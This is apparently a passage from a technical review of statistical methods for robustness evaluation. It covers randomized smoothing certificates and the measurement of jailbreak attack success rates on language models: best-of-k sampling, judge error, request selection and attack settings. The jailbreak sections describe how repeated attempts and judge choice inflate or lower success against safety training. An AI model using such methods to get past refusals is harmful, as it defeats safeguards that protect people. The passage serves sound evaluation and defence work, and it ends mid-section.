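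The evaluator can stop collecting votes at any time by using a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each vote, that all contain p with probability at least 1 − α. Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after each vote and stopping when the result looks clear doesn't give this guarantee, because each interval has its own chance of missing p, and with enough votes one of them eventually will.

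Voráček constructs confidence sequences in two ways. The first uses the union bound but computes a new interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. At 2^k votes, the interval may fail with probability α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α. Since the checks become rarer as votes accumulate, the interval is only slightly wider than one for a fixed sample size. After 131,072 unanimous votes, for example, the certified radius is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a fixed sample size.

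The second method uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote. For each candidate value of p, we set the payouts so that the game would be fair if that value were correct. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, on each vote, stakes a share q̂ of the money on A and the rest on "not A". A vote for A multiplies the money by q̂/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). After H votes for A out of t, the gambler sets the next stake to q̂ = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1), which is close to the observed share of votes for A.

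In a fair game, the probability that a gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times the starting amount is at most α (Ville's inequality). Any candidate p for which the money has reached that level can therefore be ruled out, and the remaining values form the interval. With α = 0.001, the betting method needs 13 unanimous votes to rule out p = 1/2, while a test with a sample size fixed in advance needs 10. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the betting method certifies a radius of 3.65σ, compared with 3.81σ for the fixed-size limit.

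The table shows the average number of votes per CIFAR-10 image that Voráček needed to decide whether the image was robust at a given L2 radius, with σ = 1. The first method, an earlier one, checks at only four sample sizes, from 100 to 120,000, and divides α equally among them.

| Radius | Four checks | Union bound | Betting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
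| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

All three methods need less than 5% of the usual 100,000 votes, so most of the saving comes from stopping early, regardless of the method. The four-check method needs 1.7 to 3.7 times as many votes as the betting method. When Voráček repeated the experiment with a retrained network, this ratio fell to between 1.2 and 1.9.

Early stopping shows whether the image is robust at one radius but, unlike the standard procedure, usually gives little information about larger radii. When Voráček continued sampling until the interval for p was less than 0.01 wide, both confidence sequences needed almost 200,000 votes on average.

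### Using the runner-up

The standard procedure treats all labels other than A as a single rival, so it abstains whenever p is below 1/2. If the runner-up has probability p_B, the more general radius is

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p is 45% and the runner-up has 20%, this radius is 0.36σ, while the standard procedure certifies no radius. In one of Voráček's CIFAR-10 tests, using the runner-up's probability raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

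The general formula needs an upper limit on p_B as well as a lower limit on p, and researchers disagree about how to divide α between them. Voráček gives one part to A and the other to the label with the second most votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, call this invalid because the estimates depend on one another. They start by giving each of the c classes α/c, which loosens the limits considerably on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To tighten them, they use a first round of 100 votes to group unlikely classes together, which typically leaves 3 to 5 groups.

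With 10,000 votes, dividing α by 1,000 lowers the cap from 3.20σ to 2.99σ, while dividing it by 3 lowers it only to 3.16σ.

However, Voráček's division seems valid if a separate first round chooses A. Let B be the label other than A with the highest true probability. B is unknown but doesn't depend on the second round's votes, so an upper limit calculated from B's votes fails with probability at most α/2. The label with the second most votes has at least as many as B, so its upper limit is at least as high. The lower limit on p also fails with probability at most α/2, and the union bound applies even if the two limits depend on each other. If this argument is right, grouping the classes is unnecessary.

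Delattre and colleagues also propose a larger radius for networks whose output changes slowly with the input. The radius depends on the network's steepest slope near the image, which they estimate by gradient ascent. As with CLEVER, this search can miss the steepest point, and they describe the resulting accuracies as approximations instead of guarantees. A provable limit on the slope would be valid but is often too large to be useful. For one ResNet-110, the estimated slope was 25, while multiplying the layers' limits gave about 3 trillion.

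*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) replaces the separate limits with a single limit on the margin between the top two classes. In one CIFAR-10 test, which averaged the network's output probabilities instead of counting votes, this raised certified accuracy at a margin of 0.5 from 15.7% to 17.3% with 100 samples, and from 32.2% to 32.9% with 500. Such gains shrink as the number of samples grows, because dividing α then matters less.

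Liang's largest reported gains are doubtful. In one table, the standard method certifies no images at a radius of 3.0, while the new method certifies 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5. To do this, the new method would have to raise the cap on the certified radius by at least half. But even with 100 samples, dividing α = 0.001 among ten classes lowers the cap only from 1.50σ to 1.35σ, so avoiding the division could raise it by at most 11%.

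Another set of gains, of up to 34%, comes from applying Φ⁻¹ to each output probability before averaging, although the radius formula requires averaging first. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on half the noisy copies and 0.5 on the rest. Averaging and then applying Φ⁻¹ gives 0.67, while applying Φ⁻¹ first gives 1.55. Liang uses a truncated version of Φ⁻¹, which does not necessarily remove this excess.

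### From single certificates to certified accuracy

The error probability α applies to one image. If an evaluator certifies 10,000 images with α = 0.001, on average up to ten certificates could be false. For 95% confidence that all of them are correct, the evaluator can set α to 0.05/10,000 for each image, which lowers the cap on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.67σ.

Certified accuracy can include some false certificates, so Cohen and colleagues give a lower limit on the share of a fixed test set that is truly robust. Their best ImageNet classifier at radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, for which the formula gives a lower limit of 48.4% with 95% confidence. This limit accounts only for the randomness of the noise, so it applies to those 500 images and not to the population they came from.

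A short calculation covers both sources of error. Let R be the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy at radius r, and let C be the probability that the procedure correctly labels and certifies a randomly drawn image at that radius. Images that are truly robust contribute at most R to C. Each of the others receives a false certificate with probability at most α, so

C ≤ R + α(1 − R), and therefore R ≥ (C − α)/(1 − α).

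If each image has its own noise, the results are independent zeros and ones with expectation C. The evaluator can calculate an ordinary lower confidence limit on C from these results and substitute it into the formula. The resulting limit on R has the same confidence level, and the evaluator doesn't need to reserve part of the error probability for false certificates.

For the ImageNet classifier, the exact 95% lower limit on R is about 45%, four points below the measured value. Nearly all of that gap comes from having only 500 images, and false certificates account for about a tenth of a point. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds to certify, but a test at one radius often needs fewer than the standard 100,000 votes, so stopping early could free much of that time for certifying more images.

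More images can't correct for radii that are too small, though, because C depends on the number of votes per image and is zero at radii above the cap, however robust the classifier is.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. It also assumes a vote over all possible noise, while a system in use takes a finite number of votes. To save time, Cohen and colleagues made predictions with as few as 100 votes, and they abstained when the result was unclear. They abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000.

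An attacker can make the system abstain much more often without leaving the certified radius. Suppose the base classifier is linear with two classes, and the radius is 2σ. Moving the input by 1.8σ towards the boundary lowers p to 58%. The ideal vote still gives the right label, but a system that takes 100 votes would abstain about 96% of the time.

The radius also applies only to the L2 norm. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 length of up to 1.74, so an L2 certificate needs a radius that large to cover them all. Even at radius 1.5, none of the classifiers in the CIFAR-10 table had a certified accuracy above 14%. For other norms, researchers use other noise distributions, such as uniform noise for the L1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The radius formula changes, but the evaluator still estimates a probability from votes, so the same confidence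 limits and confidence sequences apply.

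## How far do these bounds carry over to attack success rates on language models?

Randomized smoothing deliberately makes a classifier's output random. Large language models are usually random already, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators test this training with jailbreaks, attacks meant to get an answer anyway, and report the attack success rate, usually the share of requests on which the attack worked.

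We can treat a language model's response to a harmful request as a classification, where refusal is correct and compliance is an error. A judge (a person, a list of keywords or another language model) labels each response 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The attack success rate is then the error rate under attack. If the requests are independent draws from a stated population and the evaluator fixes the attack in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it does to images. The 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 19 percentage points with 50 requests and 9.6 points with 200.

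For language models, it is often less clear which population value an attack success rate estimates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define this value by a distribution of requests, a definition of success and the conditions of the attack. They argue that many published comparisons are between different population values, which error bars can't reveal. The causes are random outputs, a free choice of how many attempts count as one test, a judge that makes mistakes, and a small set of hand-picked requests. Tests of image classifiers mostly avoid these problems.

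### Success within k attempts

Repeated attempts work like random restarts of an attack on images. If one attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 1%, this is 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, although the model and the attack are unchanged.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 89% for their method on one model and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method could draw on 392 responses per request and the rival on only one. They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, 50 times each with very random sampling. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study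 had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

In practice, p varies between requests, and the population value is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over them. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives too high an answer whenever k is above 1, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so requests with a high p add little more as k grows. Suppose p is 10% for a tenth of requests and zero for the rest. The average p is 1%, and the formula gives success on 63% of requests within 100 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because attacks on the other requests never succeed.

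In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests to the open-weight model Vicuna, with one response per request. If every request had the same success probability, p = 32%, at least one of five responses would succeed on 85% of requests, but the measured rate was 66%. The shortfall is about two standard errors, and variation in p between requests would lower the five-response rate.

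The success rate for single attempts therefore doesn't determine the rate for many. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request at each of 49 randomness settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate within 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness lowered p for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and a small p is enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

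### Estimating and extrapolating the rate

Suppose an evaluator has recorded n attempts at a request, of which c succeeded, and wants the probability of success within k attempts, where k is at most n. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses an estimator that it credits to Chen and colleagues (2021):

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This is the share of all k-attempt subsets that contain a success. It is unbiased because any k independent attempts are a fair trial of k attempts, and averaging over subsets preserves the expectation. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 50%. Putting c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 41%, and that method is too low on average.

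For more attempts than the evaluator has recorded, some model of how p varies is necessary. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that withstand N attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^N, which for large N is proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have p close to zero, so the share falls slowly. If S is the share that withstand n attempts, the predicted share for N attempts is

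S·(n/N)^α.

For example, if α is 0.4 and 60% of requests withstand 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 24% withstand 1,000. The success rate would rise from 40% to 76%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

The choice of a Beta distribution matters more for longer extrapolations. A Beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0, so it implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is attempted enough times. A hundred attempts are too few to test this. If p is one in 10,000, all 100 attempts fail 99% of the time, which makes the request hard to distinguish from one that never succeeds. Over 10,000 attempts, however, the same request succeeds at least once 63% of the time.

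The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another with one attempt but more successful with 15. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking on Vicuna by changing both the number and the arrangement of attempts. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request in five separate searches, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response. When both attacks were limited to five responses, and rewriting to one search, rewriting succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%.

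A different sample of requests would be unlikely to reverse either result, because the gaps are 3.4 and 5.9 standard errors even if we treat the scores as independent. But Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once and don't claim statistical significance. They also note that the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer responses from that of fewer searches.

### The judge's mistakes

Let α now be the true success rate, TPR the judge's true positive rate (the share of real successes that it labels as successes) and FPR its false positive rate (the share of failures that it labels as successes). Real successes contribute TPR·α to the reported rate and failures contribute FPR·(1 − α), so the expected rate is

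TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Equal judge accuracy on two models is not enough for a fair comparison of their attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the model measured at 60%, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the model measured at 46%.

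If the evaluator knows both error rates, rearranging the formula removes the bias:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 50% for both models. The correction also magnifies sampling error, since it divides by TPR − FPR. With 100 requests and a reported rate of 60%, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.2 points. If the evaluator estimated TPR and FPR from 50 real successes and 50 failures that people had labelled, the standard error rises to 10.4 points. It would stay above 6.4 points even with unlimited requests, so beyond some point, labelling more responses helps more than testing more requests.

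The correction fails when the judge barely distinguishes success from failure. According to Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges in adversarial tests were on average only slightly better than chance. If TPR is 55% and FPR is 45%, the correction multiplies the half-width by ten. With 100 requests, Hoeffding's interval would then cover every possible rate.

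Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, then applied three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which scores whether a response is specific and convincing. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models, in per cent.

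| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

The low-resource language attacks rank first under keyword matching and last under the model evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which keyword matching can count as a success. If the model evaluator's success rate of 2.7% is right, keyword matching labelled at least 96% of the failures as successes. TPR − FPR is then at most 4 points, so correcting keyword matching's 96.0% would multiply its sampling error by at least 24.

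The model evaluator may be wrong too. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check it against independent labels. The persuasive prompts, which rank first under this evaluator, were also written with the same model, Qwen3-30B. They disclose this overlap, which might have favoured that attack.

False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of failures as successes, independently each time, then 50 failed attempts produce at least one false success on 39.5% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues also sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 100 times. Keyword matching found a success on 100% of requests, the classifier on 80% and the model evaluator on 50%, while an informal check by hand found one on about 42%. With a single response per request, all three judges had found no successes.

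For images, the attack gap can only make a classifier look more robust than it is, but when a fallible judge labels a language model's responses, the attack success rate can be too high or too low. An evaluator who counts success within k attempts should therefore measure TPR and FPR for the whole procedure, with one label per request, rather than for single responses.

A language model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful only if the judge labels the response harmful several times in a row. Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. They conclude that rates based on one verdict are biased upwards, but this doesn't follow, because requiring ten in a row estimates a different, stricter quantity. One verdict per response gives an unbiased estimate of how often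 the judge labels responses harmful. A harmful response that the judge recognises 95% of the time would pass the stricter test only 60% of the time. Averaging several verdicts would reduce the noise without changing what the rate estimates.

### Hand-picked requests

A concentration bound applies to requests drawn at random from a population, but evaluators usually write or select them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had intended as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, they judged only one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be clearly permitted. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, and adding more requests of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

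The requests may also resemble one another. Three of the 50 requests in Nguyen and colleagues' study concern hacking into government databases, although the selection was meant to remove near-duplicates. If similar requests tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is smaller than 50.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, tried to improve both the requests and the scoring. They reduced 1,823 questions from six collections to 200, rewrote most of them, and listed the details that a harmful answer to each would need to contain. Success rates above 90% had been claimed for some attacks on earlier benchmarks, but the best method they tested scored only about 30%. Sampling error can't explain a drop of this size, since the Hoeffding half-width with 200 requests is 9.6 points.

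However, the new score is a different metric because it averages the share of listed details in each answer, so an attack that always obtained 30% of the details would score 30%. The questions were also limited to ones that models refuse when asked plainly. Huang and colleagues used resampling to argue that adding questions would narrow the confidence interval only slowly, but this doesn't show that the questions represent what attackers ask.

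### When five seeds count as five requests

Monteuuis and colleagues report Wilson intervals for tests with 1,000 prompts, each run with five random seeds, using a sample size of 5,000. Results for the same prompt are likely to agree more often than results for different prompts, because some prompts are easier to exploit. If the correlation between results for the same prompt is ρ, the design effect is 1 + 4ρ.

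The pooled interval is too narrow for estimating the success rate on new prompts from the same source, because it does not account for the clustering. It is too wide for estimating the rate on the same 1,000 prompts with new seeds, where differences between the prompts cause no sampling error. The table gives 95% half-widths in percentage points at a success rate of 50%, using the normal approximation. The pooled method gives 1.4 in every row.

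| Correlation between seeds | Same prompts, new seeds | New prompts | Effective sample for new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1,667 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 1,000 |

We can get a plausible value for ρ from Feng and colleagues' model. Under its Beta distribution, two attempts at the same request have correlation ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). Feng and colleagues report that α is often below 1 and β below 2, in which case ρ is above 0.25. If that holds here, 5,000 pooled trials are equivalent to fewer than 2,500 independent ones.

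The paper is also inconsistent about its sample size. Its appendix gives 1,000 prompts, but the main text attributes large swings between seeds partly to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". With ten prompts, five seeds and ρ = 0.5, the half-width for new prompts would be about 24 points instead of 1.4.

### Guidance on error bars

Two recommendations from earlier sections apply directly. Miller's clustered standard errors account for repeated attempts at the same request, and NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy corresponds to the two half-width columns in the table. In each case, the evaluator should first decide whether the claim is about the listed requests or others like them.

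Recent studies of attacks on language models follow this advice unevenly. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, resamples whole test cases with replacement 10,000 times and recomputes the success rate each time. Resampling whole cases keeps dependent results together, and the spread of the rates gives a confidence interval. *Cortex* uses a similar method and warns that the interval shrinks to a point if all clusters have the same value, as they would for an attack that never succeeds, and that this is not evidence of certainty. *Cortex* also counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial, since its steps are not independent.

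*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that make AI agents leak data, names three sources of variance in a success rate, including the attack's wording, and says that a Wilson interval captures only one of them. It therefore treats its pooled rates as descriptive and doesn't rank conditions that differ by less than the variation between runs. Its main tests have 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, and many had no successes. For a test with no successes, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 14% per attempt. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time.

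Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure and saving the result for each request, so that others can make paired comparisons. They point out that 100 responses from one run aren't 100 repetitions of the experiment. This seems the most useful advice for comparing attacks, because starting the search differently may change the results on many requests at once.

### Which attack settings count?

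Many attacks have adjustable settings, and reports often give the success rate for only one or a few combinations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the best rate, the average over all tested settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. For one attack on Mistral-7B, with 36 settings and 100 requests, the best rate was 81%, the average was 15.9%, and at least one setting succeeded on every request.

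The three figures measure different things, so it is sensible to report all three, but each depends on which settings the evaluator includes. Six of the 36 settings shared one parameter value and averaged 65.7%, while the other 30 averaged 6.0%. Testing more weak settings would lower the overall average without changing the attack.

The share of requests with at least one successful attack can only rise as the evaluator adds settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests, while 43% had a success under at least one setting. False positives from the judge also raise this share. A false positive rate of 1% would by itself produce a success on 30% of requests over 36 tries. If the model's outputs are random, repeating the best setting 36 times would show how much of the increase from 17% to 43% comes from extra attempts rather than varied settings.

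In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) states that for tasks with discrete outputs, the attack success rate is a consistent estimator of a model's vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks. As the test set grows, one minus this rate approaches a value that, under his assumptions, is an upper bound on his measure of robustness, much as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

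As with images, the result doesn't cover attacks outside the family or attacks tuned on the test requests. Consistency also doesn't remove judge error. If a judge mislabels a constant share of responses, the measured success rate converges to the biased value in the formula above.

### Certificates for random changes to a prompt

Concentration bounds can also support guarantees about individual prompts. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2026) study random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as typos and different formatting. Their tests use classification tasks in which the model's first word is its answer. They certify a prompt if the model's scores favour the correct answer by more than the average shift that random changes cause plus an allowance for variation around that average. With their settings, the answer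 should then stay correct for at least 90% of random changes.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the allowance with Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the shift, and with Hoeffding's, which uses its possible range. They certified fewer prompts with Hoeffding's inequality for every model. For Qwen-3-8B with formatting changes, they certified 9.4% of prompts with Chebyshev's and none with Hoeffding's. After they adjusted the model to offset the average shift, these figures rose to 55.7% and 27.4%.

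This reverses the order found earlier for measured accuracy, and the confidence level probably explains much of the reversal. For a score between 0 and 1, Chebyshev's half-width at 90% confidence is smaller than Hoeffding's whenever the variance is below 0.15, which is 60% of its maximum. At 99.9% confidence, the variance would have to be below 0.004. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance but would not necessarily help. If the evaluator knows only the variance and range of the shift, the second term of Bernstein's formula alone is about as large as the whole range for a single random change at 90% confidence.

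These certificates cover typical accidental changes, so they correspond to probabilistic robustness rather than robust accuracy. They don't bound an attack success rate, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random.

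## Which trade-offs decide the choice of a robustness metric?

When evaluators choose between robustness metrics, the more relevant one is often harder to estimate. For example, they can easily sample random changes to an input, but an attacker looks for the worst change, which they can't find by sampling.

### Between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a family of metrics that runs from average to worst-case loss. If ℓ(δ) is the classifier's loss on an input after adding noise δ, the metric for that input is

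(E[ ℓ(δ)^q ])^(1/q),

and the score is its average over D. With q = 1, this is the average loss under noise. Larger values of q give more weight to the largest losses, and in the limit only the worst perturbation counts.

The simplest estimator draws random perturbations, averages ℓ^q and takes the q-th root. As q grows, fewer draws contribute much to the average. If the loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, weighting each draw by ℓ^q reduces the effective number of draws to (2q + 1)/(q + 1)² of the actual number. With 500 draws, that is 375 for q = 1, 87 for q = 10, 10 for q = 100 and 1 for q = 1,000. The estimate is also too low on average, and it cannot exceed the largest loss drawn.

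Rice and colleagues instead estimate the metric by path sampling. If z(t) is the expectation of ℓ^t, the slope of ln z(t) is the average of ln ℓ over noise whose density is proportional to ℓ^t times the original density. Integrating this slope from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the metric. The algorithm therefore raises t from 0 to q in small steps, uses gradients to move the noise towards higher losses, and returns the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

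The table shows average losses for three CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 0.03. Lower is better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 100, random draws | q = 100, path sampling | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.453 | 1.153 | 2.718 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.717 | 1.490 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 1.411 |

At q = 100, the choice of estimator changes which network ranks first. With random draws, the network trained on noise has the lowest loss, but with path sampling its loss is twice that of the adversarially trained network. Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as the more accurate one, which is reasonable because random draws give estimates that are too low. However, path sampling can err in either direction, and no exact value is available to check it against.

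Even q = 1,000 can be far from the worst case. The standard network's estimate at that value is 4.991, about a quarter of its loss under attack. By Markov's inequality, if one image has this value, losses more than twice as large occur in at most one part in 10^301 of its noise region. An attacker may still find them, because a region with a tiny share of the volume can still be wide. In 3,072 dimensions, a box with sides 20% shorter than the original has only about one part in 10^298 of its volume.

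### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes "quantile accuracy", the share of inputs on which noise causes an error with probability at most ρ. A smaller ρ makes the requirement stricter but increases the number of noise samples needed to test it. Showing with 95% confidence that one input meets the requirement takes about 3/ρ samples without an error.

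With too few draws, the score can be wrong in either direction. Suppose an evaluator sets ρ at 1% and passes any image with at most one failure in 100 draws. An image with a true failure rate of 2% passes 40% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% fails 9% of the time. Testing more images doesn't remove the resulting bias.

A small ρ may still be far from the worst case. For a linear classifier and uniform noise in an L2 ball of radius ε, quantile accuracy equals robust accuracy at a smaller budget. In 3,072 dimensions, that budget is about 4% of ε when 1% of perturbations are ignored, and about 11% when one in a billion is ignored. Robey and colleagues prove that, for data from two Gaussian distributions, the unavoidable loss of accuracy from requiring robustness disappears in high dimensions for every positive ρ, but not for ρ = 0.

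Their experiments show the same contrast. Of ten training methods on CIFAR-10, theirs had the highest quantile accuracy at ρ = 1% (88.55%) and the lowest accuracy under a PGD attack (0.71%). The adversarial training method DALE scored 82.90% and 50.02% on the same two metrics.

Robey and colleagues also use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst share α of losses. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024)

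 gives bounds on the error of a CVaR estimate, which it credits to Brown (2007). If losses lie between 0 and 1, and each bound may fail with probability δ, the true value is at most

√( 5·ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

above the estimate and at most √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) / α below it. (*Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* omits a minus sign from the second bound.) The first bound depends on αn, the number of draws in the tail. With 10,000 draws and α = 5%, the 95% interval extends 0.22 above the estimate and 0.27 below it, while Hoeffding's half-width for the average loss is 0.014. With α = 1%, the lower half of the interval is longer than the whole range of losses.

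The interval can be narrower if the tail losses are similar. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band limits how much probability sampling error can move into or out of the tail. If the worst 7% of losses all lie between 0.8 and 1, the half-width at α = 5% is at most 0.054.

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) extends such bounds to samples from a substitute distribution, such as simulated sensor noise. For losses between 0 and 1, if the two cumulative distributions differ by at most one percentage point, the substitution changes the average loss by at most 0.01 but can change the CVaR at α = 5% by 0.2.

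### Stronger attacks or more images?

With a fixed computing budget, an evaluator who attacks each image for longer can attack fewer images. When accuracy under attack is used to estimate robust accuracy, the error is, with 95% confidence, at most the attack gap plus the Hoeffding half-width. In ten hours, an attack that takes 60 seconds per image covers 600 images, which gives a half-width of 5.5 percentage points. A one-second attack covers 36,000 images, which gives a half-width of 0.7 points. By this bound, the slower attack is the better choice if its gap is at least 4.8 points smaller.

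An attack of intermediate length may be better than either. Suppose the gap is 10 points after one second and is inversely proportional to the square root of the time per image. The sum of the gap and the half-width is then 10.7 points for the one-second attack and 6.8 for the 60-second attack. It is lowest at about 14 seconds per image and 2,600 images, where the gap and the half-width are both 2.7 points. The evaluator doesn't know how the gap shrinks, but can run the attack for different lengths of time on a few images and see whether accuracy is still falling.

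*ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) gives average running times per ImageNet image for several benchmarks of the time. The table converts these to ten-hour tests.

| Benchmark | Seconds per image | Images in ten hours | Half-width in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBIC | 43 | 837 | 4.7 |
| RobustBench | 48 | 750 | 5.0 |
| RobustVision | 200 | 180 | 10.1 |
| ADBD | 360 | 100 | 13.6 |

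(The half-widths are for a share of images, although some of these benchmarks report distances.)

Evaluators can also combine a fast attack with a slow one. Suppose 60% of images withstand a one-second attack, and a 60-second attack breaks a tenth of those, so that accuracy under both is 54%. Three designs estimate this figure in ten hours, with these 95% half-widths by the normal approximation:

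- The slow attack on 600 images, assuming it also breaks every image that the fast one breaks, gives 4.0 points.
- The fast attack first, then the slow one on every surviving image, covers 973 images and gives 3.1 points.
- The fast attack on 18,000 images, then the slow one on 300 randomly chosen survivors, gives 2.1 points.

The last design multiplies the share of inputs that survive the fast attack by the share of the chosen survivors that also withstand the slow one. It is the most precise because the fast attack determines most of the outcomes with little compute.

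### Clipping large values

Capping a distance or loss makes Hoeffding's inequality usable but discards information about the largest values. Two classifiers whose radii all exceed the cap get the same score, even if one has radii ten times as large. Lowering the cap narrows the confidence interval but increases the difference between the capped mean and the true mean.

Maho and colleagues found that accuracy under attack falls roughly exponentially as the allowed distortion grows, which suggests a way to choose the cap c. If the fall is exponential, the measured radii of correctly classified images follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. Clipping the radii at c lowers their mean by μ·e^(−c/μ), while Hoeffding's half-width is c times its value for a score between 0 and 1. With 10,000 radii, the sum of these two errors is smallest at c = 4.3μ, where clipping lowers the mean by 1.4%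 and the half-width is 5.8% of μ. With 100 radii, the best cap is 2.0μ, where clipping lowers the mean by 14% and the half-width is 27% of μ.

The median radius needs no cap. Maho and colleagues report a version called the half-distortion, the distortion that halves a classifier's initial accuracy. With 10,000 exponentially distributed radii, the median's 95% confidence interval extends only about 3% to either side. However, the median does not depend on how large the radii above it are.

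*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) shows that an evaluator can estimate CVaR from truncated losses, even though CVaR depends on the largest losses. For heavy-tailed losses, the result assumes a bounded moment, which limits how much extreme values can contribute. The probability of a large estimation error then falls exponentially with the sample size. The losses no longer need to be bounded, but the evaluator has to make an assumption about their tail, which is hard to check because extreme losses are rare in any sample.

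### Accuracy inside or outside the score

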